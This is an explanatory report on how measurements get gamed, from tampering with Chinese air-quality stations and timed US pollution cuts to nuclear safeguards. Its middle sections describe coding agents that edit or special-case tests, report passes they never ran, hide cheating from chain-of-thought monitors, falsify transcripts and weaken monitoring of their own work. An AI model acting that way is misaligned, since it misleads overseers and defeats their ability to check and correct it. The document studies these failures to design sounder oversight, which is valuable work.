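In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the change to estimate how much pollution the earlier reports had left out. They had data from 654 stations in 123 cities, including each city's connection date and daily readings of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across). The equipment and method for measuring PM10 stayed the same, and connecting a city's stations does not make its air dirtier, so a sudden rise in reported PM10 on the connection date indicates earlier under-reporting.

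Their method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend to the readings before the date and another to the readings after it, then measures the step between them. In simplified form,

*P* = *β* · *A* + *f*(*t*) + weather + station + month + error,

where *P* is reported PM10, *A* is 0 before automation and 1 afterwards, *t* is the number of days from automation, and *f* is a trend that may differ on the two sides. The step is *β*.

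The old reports understated particle concentrations by about 35 µg/m³. The published figure of 35% is this shortfall as a share of the average after automation, 99.5 µg/m³. To correct a typical report from just before automation, a reader would have had to raise it by more than half.

A second estimate is lower. Greenstone and colleagues trained a neural network on data from after automation to predict PM10 from satellite readings and weather, then applied it to the earlier period. The average it predicted was 29% above the reported one, which would mean the reports had left out a little over a fifth of the PM10.

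The researchers also checked whether something else could have caused the step. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump when the stations were automated, and neither did the US consulates' monitors in five Chinese cities. The weather changed smoothly across the date, and new rules requiring more hours of data per day did not explain the step. Some cities might have timed their connection for the end of the dirty season to hide the change. In the 84 cities that connected exactly on their deadline, where this is less likely, the step was 57 µg/m³.

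PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials had little to gain from under-reporting other pollutants. For comparison, reported sulphur dioxide showed no significant step, and reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%.

Under-reporting was widespread but uneven. Among the 74 cities with enough data to analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant rise, and the estimate was above 75 µg/m³ in 12. Poorer cities and cities with dirtier air were more likely to have under-reported.

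These estimates cover only the tampering that automation stopped. An official who could no longer edit the report might still be able to tamper with the readings at the station.

### Cotton in the sampler

Officials in the Chang'an district of Xi'an tampered with an air-quality monitoring station in early 2016. It was one of the city's 13 stations in the national network. It sent readings to the China Environmental Monitoring Centre in Beijing every hour, an outside company maintained it, and unauthorised people were forbidden to enter.

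According to *Guiding Case No. 104*, a case summary on the United Nations environmental law portal InforMEA, the station moved to a university roof on 4 February 2016. The head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to obtain a key and memorise the password to the monitors. He and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the machines that sampled the air. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. The unit's head told the court that the director of the district's environmental bureau had ordered them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". The director said he had only acquiesced.

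The Monitoring Centre noticed unusually low figures in an audit on 5 March. Two of the subordinates entered the station on 7 and 9 March and deleted the surveillance footage. The court later compared the station's PM10 readings with those of neighbouring stations.

| Time | Chang'an station | Nearby stations, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | 361 to 213 | 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | 188 to 426 | 318 to 310 |
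| 6 March, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | 426 to 309 | 310 to 304 |

The sudden rise on 6 March is as suspicious as the fall the evening before. Officials sometimes took the cotton out when readings became implausibly low and put it back when pollution rose, which would produce sudden changes like these.

The neighbouring stations provided an independent measurement, since a key to one roof gave no access to the others. Comparing their readings revealed the tampering because it was crude. A steady reduction of a few per cent would have been much harder to distinguish from ordinary differences between neighbourhoods.

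### Does blocking a sampler damage a computer system?

In June 2017, the Xi'an Intermediate People's Court sentenced five defendants to between 15 and 22 months in prison for disrupting a computer information system, an offence under Article 286 of China's Criminal Law. The Supreme People's Court later issued the ruling as Guiding Case 104, one of a series that Chinese judges are expected to consult in similar cases.

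The charge is surprising because the cotton did not change the software or the stored readings. The computer correctly processed the measurements it received, but the air had passed through the cotton before reaching the sensor.

The court relied on two official interpretations of the law then in force. One defined computer systems broadly enough to include automated equipment that processes data. The other, on environmental crime, classed interfering with a monitoring system's sampling as disrupting a computer system if it severely distorted the data. The court treated the sampler as an integral part of the monitoring system. It reasoned that the system had malfunctioned because cotton altered the flow of air through the sampler and made the data false.

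Article 286 also requires that the act have severe consequences. The court cited the false readings that went out live to the public and into the environment ministry's rankings of 74 cities. The ministry had reported those rankings to the State Council, China's cabinet.

A Chinese law article, *环境监测中干扰采样行为的刑法定性* (2024), on how criminal law should classify interference with sampling, argues that the ruling is wrong. It objects that the courts let an official interpretation override the wording of the statute, relied on the interest the law protects instead of the elements of the crime, and confused a system's failure to achieve its purpose with a failure to operate. On this view, Article 286 protects the normal running of a computer, and physical interference with sampling does not fall under the article's first two paragraphs.

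The reasoning does have the weakness raised in the last objection. If a system counts as malfunctioning whenever its output no longer matches the air outside, someone could "disrupt" it without touching any part of it. The court didn't have to go that far, because the interpretation explicitly named sampling and the defendants had physically obstructed the machine. The court's broad view of the system is still the useful one for an overseer, because the cotton was signal tampering at the instrument, and an engineer who inspected only the computer would have missed it.

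The dispute concerns which crime this was, since environmental law already prohibited falsifying monitoring data.

### Spraying the air around a station

Other officials changed the air near the station without touching the equipment. A mist cannon sprays fine water droplets to bring down dust. Cities can use one to suppress dust generally, but using it near a station lowers the reading while leaving most of the city's air unchanged. This is staging, because the sampler accurately measures air that no longer represents the city's.

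The evidence consists mainly of official announcements. The Daily Star's *China punishes officials for tampering with smog monitoring* reports that officials in the cities of Xinyu and Xinyang were penalised for spraying water on air-quality sensors. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) covers two incidents in Hunan province in which mist cannons lowered readings. China's environment ministry also said that such machines had interfered with monitoring, but Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) notes that the ministry gave neither dates nor the size of the effect. These cases show that the method was used, but not how much it distorted the national figures.

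The Chinese environment ministry's rules on falsified monitoring data, *环境监测数据弄虚作假行为判定及处理办法*, took effect in 2016. A single clause classifies blocking, covering or spraying as tampering if it interferes with either the sampling inlet or the air immediately around it. Selectively recording readings and changing stored data also count as tampering. The rules use "forgery" only for inventing data without any real monitoring.

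Guiding Case 104 settled criminal liability only for physical obstruction. The interpretation the Xi'an court applied referred to interference with sampling, which might also cover heavy spraying, but the court did not need to decide that.

The 2016 rules define tampering as deliberate interference, but intent can be hard to prove when a street-cleaning vehicle passes a station. A more practical notice from the Jiangsu Department of Ecology and Environment, *省生态环境厅关于进一步明确生态环境监测设施保护范围的通知*, puts the area inside a station's fence off limits or, where there is no fence, everything within 20 metres of the sampler. It bans spraying there for any reason.

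Such a ban would not have worked in the storeroom, but a city can clean its air without treating the few metres around a sampler. Even so, a cannon just outside the zone could still affect the reading.

The national rules also reduce the incentive to tamper. If the ministry finds that a city has tampered with data used in certain pollution rankings, it replaces the data with the highest concentration ever recorded for that day or month. Tampering can therefore leave a city ranked much worse than its true readings would have.

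### Clean air on sampling days

A polluter can also leave the station and its surroundings alone and pollute less only while someone is measuring. The United States gave polluters an opportunity to do this by publishing its monitoring dates in advance.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges whether counties meet national limits on particle pollution. A county that fails can face stricter rules for factories and lose federal highway money. Most monitors collected particles on filters that staff had to handle and laboratories had to analyse. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $41,000 a year to run daily and $21,000 to run every sixth day. Many sites therefore ran only every sixth day, and the agency published the next year's sampling calendar each December.

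In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared monitored and unmonitored days using satellite measurements of aerosol, the fine particles suspended in the air, at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, any difference that recurs every sixth day is likely to come from the monitoring schedule.

Aerosol levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another, so pollution fell only on monitored days. Zou then looked for the same gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one.

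| Sites | Gap between unmonitored and monitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored every sixth day | 1.6% |
| Monitored every third day | Under 0.3%, not significant |
| Monitored every day | None detected |
| Monitoring other pollutants, mostly every sixth day, with no legal limits | None detected |
| Sixth-day sites that later closed | 2.1% before closure, none afterwards |

The closed sites are the strongest evidence that the gap was not a coincidence of the calendar, because the official monitoring schedule continued after the monitors had gone. After a site closed, pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had cut back on monitored days without making up for it later in the week.

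The gap was larger when a county had more to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's average PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) was above the annual limit of 15 µg/m³, but there was no detectable gap when pollution was far below the limit.

This could affect enforcement. In a rough calculation, if air is 7% dirtier on the five unmonitored days out of six, the six-day average is about 5.8% above the monitored value. A county that measures exactly 15 µg/m³ would have a true average of nearly 15.9 and be over the limit. With the ordinary gap of 1.6%, the true average would be 15.2. Both estimates assume that particles at ground level vary in proportion to the satellite measure, which covers the whole column of air and comes from a single pass at about 10:30 a.m.

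Individual factories would have struggled to coordinate pollution cuts on monitored days, so Zou looked at local governments, which can issue "Action Day" warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. Warnings were 10% more likely to begin on monitored days. The monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. This explains only part of the pollution gap between monitored and unmonitored days, but it shows officials using a legitimate public-health measure on days when it also improved their pollution figures.

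Timed behaviour resembles staging, except that it changes the air on selected days instead of in selected places. The filters accurately recorded cleaner air, and residents benefited from it on those days. The error was treating monitored days as typical.

Zou doubts that random sampling dates, an obvious remedy, would be easy to use, because filter sampling needs planned visits and dates set at the start of the year might leak, especially if local governments help to coordinate the response. More frequent measurement has better evidence behind it. The gap nearly disappears at sites sampled every third day, although Zou still found signs of gaming at some of these sites, which had no daily monitor nearby. Continuous monitors leave no unmonitored day to exploit, but at the rate of replacement when Zou wrote, the PM2.5 network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

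### Where the effort went

The cotton and mist cannons came to light after automatic transmission ended the easiest form of under-reporting in China. It is unclear whether officials switched from altering reports to altering stations. The Xi'an case suggests they did, since a bureau that could still submit its own figures would not have needed to tamper with the station. But nobody has a count of blocked samplers or sprayed stations from before automation, and real-time data made such tampering easier to detect. Regulators told Greenstone and colleagues that selective reporting and misreporting were the typical methods, and that spraying may have been less common in routine reporting.

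There is better evidence that cities concentrated their genuine efforts to reduce pollution near the monitors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (2024) used satellite data and found that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2% compared with areas farther away. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025), the effect on whole cities was small and not statistically significant. This is a milder problem than spraying because the air near the monitors did improve, but the stations would overstate progress elsewhere.

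Axbard and Deng's *Informed Enforcement* (2024) is more favourable to the monitors. It found that they led officials to take more action against polluting firms, improved the targeting of that action and reduced pollution overall. The two studies differ on the size of the wider benefit, but both found that officials responded to being measured.

The clearest case of displacement followed another attempt to secure the stations. In 2016, the central government transferred their operation from city governments to six private companies. It chose the companies through a national tender and paid them itself so that cities would have no influence over them, but it did not stop cities from hiring the same companies for other work.

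Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that after the reform, the chance that a city would give a contract to the company running its own stations rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five companies. The increase came mainly from cities whose top official was still young enough for promotion. For comparison, in an average quarter of 2015, 12.5% of the city-company pairs in their data had signed a contract.

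After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, while satellite measurements of the surrounding air showed no significant change. Local regulators also penalised fewer polluters within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to those farther away, so a real clean-up is unlikely to explain the lower readings.

Fisman and colleagues infer from this pattern that the companies reciprocated. The data do not show how anyone lowered the readings. The satellite figures are averages over a 10-kilometre radius, so they would not distinguish an altered instrument from spraying beside it. In either case, locks and cameras would have done little to stop a company authorised to enter.

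China has since restricted the contracts through the State Council's *生态环境监测条例* (2025), a regulation on environmental monitoring that took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids monitoring contractors from accepting work that may create a conflict of interest and sets fines of 20,000 to 200,000 yuan for violations. It also provides for disciplinary action against officials who falsify public monitoring data or hint that others should do so. Fisman's data end in 2018, so they can't show whether the ban works.

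Satellites made most of these findings possible, but they can't replace the stations because their readings correspond only loosely to those on the ground. Averaged over hundreds of stations, satellite readings can reveal a 3% discrepancy that would be impossible to prove at any single station. Some satellite datasets are also not fully independent of the stations. Fisman and colleagues rejected a more detailed dataset because its makers had used ground-station readings to produce it, so any tampering at the stations could have carried over into it.

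## Coding agents, the tests that grade them and the records they leave

Coding agents often have authorised access to the instruments that measure their work, just as the companies that ran China's monitoring stations did. A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs software to carry out a request. It usually works in a folder that holds both the program and its *tests*, short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

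The outcome is a program that does what the user asked, and the scene is the program's behaviour on the inputs that the tests use. The tests are the instrument. The channel includes the test results, the logs, the agent's final report and its *transcript*, the record of what it read, wrote and ran. The reviewer may be a person, another model or a training program that turns a pass into reward. The agent has to write the program, and it can often write to the tests and much of the channel too, so it can often alter three links at once.

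Suppose a user asks for a function that gives the number of days in any month, and the tests check three months. An agent could write a function that contains only those three answers. This is staging, because the tests are intact and correctly report what the function does on the inputs they cover. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 long programming tasks, found a range of such cases. Some agents built features that worked one at a time but failed together, while others stored the test answers in a table instead of writing the real program. The features that failed together may be poor workmanship, like the addition function in the function-correctness benchmark that doubled its first number.

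An agent could also delete the test for February, which alters the instrument. Some agents leave the test file alone but write code that interferes with the comparison the test makes. This is the same kind of tampering as the cotton in the sampler, because the fault is in the measurement. If the agent reports that the tests passed when it never ran them, it has falsified the channel.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

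When a coding agent passes the tests on an ordinary task, someone has to judge whether it did so honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided that judgement by making honest success impossible. It took tasks from two established collections, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs in large open-source projects), and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written task.

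In the "one-off" version, one expected answer is wrong, for example 3 where the task implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, an extra test contradicts an existing one by expecting a different answer for the same input. Agents had instructions to follow the written task, to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to modify the tests, so any pass counts as cheating.

For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the known correct fix or an empty change could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. They could not run this check on the 103 short problems, which have no standard solutions.

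GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks than of harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a hard task may take an agent longer to understand, even if it is only looking for a shortcut.

The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 often used other methods too, including writing code for particular tests. Locking the test files would therefore reduce cheating much more for some models than for others.

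These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the benchmark measures what an agent does when its task is impossible. As in the example of the storeroom in a heatwave, tampering is then the only way to get a good reading.

### What the defences cost

Zhong and colleagues also tested several defences.

| Defence | What it protects | Effect on cheating | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
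| Hiding the tests | The instrument, and the scene against code fitted to known tests | Falls to near zero | Agents solve fewer genuine tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | The instrument's files | Falls most for models that mainly edit tests | Little, but staging remains possible |
| Letting the agent report an impossible task | No link directly, but it gives the agent an honest way to finish | GPT-5 falls from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12% | A small loss on genuine tasks |
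| Stricter instructions | Any link, if the agent complies | GPT-5 falls from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheats on 33% | No significant loss on genuine tasks |

Hiding the tests stops programmers from using them legitimately to find out where their code fails, whereas read-only tests still allow this. The option to report an impossible task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models. The figures for stricter instructions come from the short problems. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate only from 54% to 66%.

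Letting an agent submit several attempts, with feedback after each failure, raised the average pass rate on genuine tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. One explanation is that agents turn to cheating after honest attempts fail, but evidence from newer models points against this. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude 5.5 models on the short problems and found that cheating runs did not have longer streaks of failures behind them than honest runs. In 16 of 55 cheats, the agent wrote code to fit the faulty test before running any tests.

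Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of Ghosh's 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), compared with 2.8% for the larger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Sonnet cheated only on one-off tasks, where it added a special case for the faulty test. Agents in this study had different tools and fewer submissions than in most of the 2025 runs on these problems, so the rates do not show whether models have improved.

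Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated 60 of the one-off tasks. Without the sentence, Sonnet had cheated on 22. It cheated on 8 when told there would be an AI reviewer, 6 when told there would be a human one, 6 when told "This session is recorded," and 1 when simply asked not to special-case tests. Sonnet passed about as many of the genuine tasks as before.

The plain request worked, which suggests that fear of detection was not the whole explanation. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second workspace and falsely described it as unrecorded. If the notices had only led Sonnet to hide its cheating, the cheating should have moved to that workspace, but none of the four remaining cases occurred there. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest shift.

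### When training rewards the cheat

An agent rewarded for cheating on a test during training may also learn something more general. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained language models on a series of artificial tasks that rewarded dishonest shortcuts, starting with flattery, and then gave them access to the code that calculated their reward. Zhong and colleagues recount that the trained models sometimes altered both the reward function and the training code to get a high reward and avoid detection. This was an early demonstration that a model could go from pleasing a reviewer to altering the code that scores it without being trained to alter that code.

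Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied cheating on coding tasks that the company had used in real training. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through training on synthetic documents, and then trained it on tasks where those cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

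One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. A model rewarded for a cheat that its instructions forbid may learn that breaking rules is rewarded, but the same behaviour breaks no rule if the instructions allow it. The change largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, but the model still learned to cheat. Because the remedy doesn't block tampering itself, developers who use it still need to secure their tests or use a training method that removes the gain from tampering.

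Preventing the cheats also worked when developers could do it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) shows how developers can check whether they have succeeded. It trained four openly available models with the same two ways of supplying information about cheats. A grader with known gaps supplied the reward, and a stricter one was used only for auditing. If the first grader's pass rate rises and the second's does not, the model is learning to exploit the gaps. The strict grader stays useful because it never affects the reward, so training doesn't push the model to find its weaknesses.

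### Lower rates in 2026, and a reason for caution

Companies now publish cheating rates in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when told not to. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively.

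OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger change. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking exercises and planted an easier target, which the models had no permission to attack, in the surrounding test system. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

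Part of the improvement may depend on the models recognising a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a test environment with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's results resemble those from the American counties where the air was cleaner on sampling days. However, this was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

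Larger evaluations raise the same doubt. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote about being under evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes a similar complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, a judge model linked Mythos's internal signs of recognising a test to a choice Mythos made, but Anthropic gives little indication of how much Mythos's behaviour changed.

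OpenAI has some evidence that the improvement is real. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work, giving each model the same conversation to continue. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model had written about being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. A model could have recognised a test without writing about it, but the tasks did come from ordinary work.

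### Answers the agent already had

A correct program can also mislead an overseer who wants to know how skilled the agent is. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes coding agents that searched online for the published solution to the bug they were supposed to fix. That is a good outcome for a user who only wants working software, but a researcher can't use the score to measure ability, even though nobody altered the tests and the program works.

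Researchers call it *contamination* when information about the answer reaches the model by a route other than the ability under test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts contamination into five types by the precaution each one defeats.

| Type | What reached the model | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording | Keeping the questions private |
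| Derivative | The documents that the question came from | Tracing sources, or asking questions that combine several |
| Temporal | A later event that settled the answer | Questions still unsettled when the training data ends |
| Distributional | Many questions with the same pattern | Altered or newly generated questions |
| Acquired | The answer itself, during the test | Cleaning and isolating the test environment, and reviewing transcripts |

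A private set of questions closes only the first route, though many developers treat it as a complete solution. The last type depends on what one agent did in one run, so a benchmark's publishers can't certify in advance that it won't happen, and whoever reports a score has to check for it. None of the 38 documents that Angulo and colleagues analysed addressed all five types. Their categories also need refining, since two outside readers often disagreed about whether the acquired type applied to a document.

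The taxonomy leaves out tampering with the grader. Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from what the taxonomy covers by asking whether an action gives the agent information about the answer or changes how the scorer treats an answer that is already settled. Isolating the agent from the internet helps with the first, but the second needs a better-protected scorer.

They also refuse to count an instruction against looking up answers as a safeguard, because a certificate can't depend on the system under test obeying instructions. The same objection applies to Ghosh's one-sentence notices. They are an easy way to reduce cheating, but an overseer can't cite them as proof that a particular result was obtained honestly.

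### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of working, before they act or answer. This gives overseers a second way to detect cheating, because an agent may write that it is going to fit its code to the test. Another model, called a monitor, can check these passages for signs of misbehaviour.

In a 2025 study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, which Ghosh summarises, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only actions and outputs.

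The weakness of this signal is that the agent being overseen writes it. Designers can't stop an agent from changing its own reasoning. If a developer lowers the reward whenever the monitor finds evidence of cheating in the reasoning, the agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by leaving the cheating out of what it writes, and the second option also keeps the reward for cheating. Baker and colleagues found that under too much of this pressure, models kept cheating and learned to hide their intent. The monitor then reports fewer problems, and a developer who watches only the monitor may conclude that the training worked.

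OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading written reasoning in training. It has since discovered that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear damage but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI reported that *monitorability*, the extent to which a monitor can work out what a model did, fell substantially with GPT-6 Astra. In its tests, a monitor answers a question about a completed task, such as whether the model exploited a flaw in the grading. The score combines the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases it clears. The score's name, "g-mean²", implies that the two are multiplied, so a monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% would score 0.72.

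Monitors that read only Astra's reasoning scored lower than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol across most reasoning lengths. Much of the difference arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when it wrote at length, but did not close on every task. Monitors that read only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol. OpenAI attributes some of that gain to clearer answers and some to quirks of the tests. Monitors that could read both reasoning and actions did worse overall.

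A related measure is how far a model can control its reasoning on request. OpenAI asked models to solve problems while following an arbitrary rule about their reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. The ability is harmless in itself, but a model that can reshape its reasoning when asked might also be able to do so when a monitor is reading it.

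OpenAI does not know why this control increased during training, though it is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. The control rose together with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the working for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so the risk may be greatest for misbehaviour that takes little thought. OpenAI released Astra because its other tests showed that the model behaved better than Sol. That is a reasonable argument for releasing this model, but it makes the company more dependent on behavioural tests as models get better at recognising them.

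OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways of checking models beyond reading their reasoning. One candidate is monitoring internal states, as the probes in the diamond-vault experiments did. Unlike written reasoning, these states are not produced for a reader, but training a model against such a monitor could make the monitor unreliable too.

### Records outside the agent's reach

An overseer who reads a transcript needs to know who could have changed it. Many agents work on the machine that stores their logs, and a monitor can be no more reliable than the logs it reads.

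Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined agent transcripts from a July 2026 incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contained passages the agents had falsified to deceive an automated scorer. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, ABC News reported. Red-team evaluations, in which testers tell a model to escape detection, have found overall that monitors do much better when given the model's actions as well as its reasoning, but that OpenAI's working system still misses some sabotage.

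The practical lesson is to enforce monitoring and record-keeping from outside the agent's reach, and to treat a missing record as an alarm.

Ghosh's experiments show one way to do this. The agent worked inside a sealed environment, while a program outside it recorded and cryptographically signed every command. After the agent stopped, the researchers copied its files and ran hidden tests on the copy. In a demonstration with scripted agents, a rewritten transcript fooled a simple automated judge, but the outside record still contained the commands missing from the transcript. When Ghosh deleted four entries from a signed record, the verification program rejected it.

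The outside record also showed actions that were not visible in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed a test and then restored it, so the final files showed no edit. In five of the 40 runs in a separate trial, it reported that the tests had passed when it had not yet run any, and it later corrected all five reports. It never altered its own transcript in that trial, but with only 40 runs, the true rate could be as high as 8.8%.

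A language model judging the records of 55 cheats by the Claude models caught all of them, while fixed rules applied to the same records caught only 27. The judge also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, though for things the agents had really done. Three had bent their code to fit a genuine task with a faulty test, and the other two had tried to install extra software. The judge did just as well from the agents' final reports, because every agent admitted its special case when Ghosh asked for a report. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report takes little effort, but it only works while agents answer honestly.

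These were short programs with obvious cheats, and the judge was itself a Claude model. On the large SWE-bench projects, the monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested in 2025 caught only 42% to 65% of cheats. Some of the agents wrote plausible justifications for their code, and the monitors accepted them. The transcripts in those cases were complete and accurate, so the error was in the review.

A complete transcript also can't prove that an agent stayed inside its test environment. Angulo and colleagues point out that an agent able to break out may also be able to alter the transcript, so they ask evaluators to monitor the boundary separately. Evaluators also need to notice when that monitoring stops. With an ordinary alert system, a security team can't tell a disabled alarm from a day without incidents. If the system has to send a signed message at regular intervals, a missing message is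 evidence that something is wrong.

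## Nuclear safeguards: measuring in a building the inspected party controls

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also treats missing reports from its equipment as a warning. The agency checks that governments do not turn uranium and plutonium from civilian nuclear programmes into weapons. Its cameras and detectors regularly report their own condition so that inspectors can notice a failure or tampering in time to act. Inspectors need these reports because the equipment is in plants that the inspected party runs, where the operator's staff control the doors and the electricity and no inspector is present between visits.

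The IAEA wants a country's nuclear material to stay in peaceful use. Its main source of information is the accounts that the plant's operator keeps and the government submits. Inspectors then compare these accounts with what they can see and measure for themselves.

The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists ways a state might hide a *diversion*, the removal of material from its declared use. The state could stage what inspectors see, by putting dummy fuel assemblies where real ones had been or by borrowing material from another plant while inspectors count. It could also tamper with cameras and seals, falsify the accounts, or make it hard for inspectors to get in.

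### What each protection leaves behind

| Protection | What it protects | What inspectors find if someone defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | The contents of a container | A broken loop, the wrong markings or a logged opening |
| Tamper-indicating enclosure | A camera or detector | Physical damage or an electronic trace |
| Authentication at the sensor | Data on its way to the reviewer | A record that fails its check |
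| A second device of another kind | The evidence, if the first device fails | Two records that disagree |
| Unannounced visit | The scene | Missing or substituted material, or a refusal to admit them |
| Analysis in an outside laboratory | The measurement | A result that differs from the declared one |

A *seal* joins the moving parts of a container, such as its lid and body. A passive seal is a loop of wire or optical fibre with a numbered body that has unique markings. An active seal adds a battery-powered circuit that monitors the loop and records every opening and closing. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the fastening, because an intact seal on the lid means little if there is a hole in the back. Some spent-fuel containers are too heavy to lift and check underneath, so inspectors can instead seal them to something immovable. An intact seal then shows that the container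 has not moved.

To authenticate data, the equipment attaches a cryptographic code to each record. Inspectors use the code to check that the record came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. This protects the record after the device creates it, but does not verify what the device measured. If a camera faces a dummy fuel assembly, its image will still pass the check.

The codes also depend on the security of the device that makes them. If someone compromises a part that holds secret information, the IAEA can no longer authenticate the device's data or use them to draw independent conclusions. The agency therefore checks equipment for weaknesses before approving it, sometimes with outside experts.

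Replacing a seal with a perfect copy would leave no trace. When material is hard to remeasure, the IAEA normally applies two forms of protection, such as a seal and a camera. The second adds little if the same method defeats both, as with the storeroom's two thermometers.

### Why the equipment reveals tampering instead of preventing it

Anyone with wire cutters can break a wire seal. The IAEA accepts this because its task is to verify the material, which the operator and the state still control. Operators have to move fuel, repair machines and deal with emergencies, and a barrier strong enough to keep them out could make a plant unsafe. A government would also have the time and tools to defeat any barrier that inspectors could reasonably install.

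A more realistic goal is to make sure that interference leaves evidence that inspectors find soon enough. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to turn diverted plutonium metal into finished metal components for a weapon, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. A seal that inspectors check once a year gives good evidence about that year, but the evidence could come far too late for plutonium metal.

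The IAEA also expects the risk of early detection to deter states, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

A broken seal does not prove a diversion, because people break seals by accident and operators sometimes have to break them in an emergency. The IAEA settles such cases by measuring the material itself, so its inspectors need access to the material and a reliable way to measure it.

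### Visits on days the operator cannot predict

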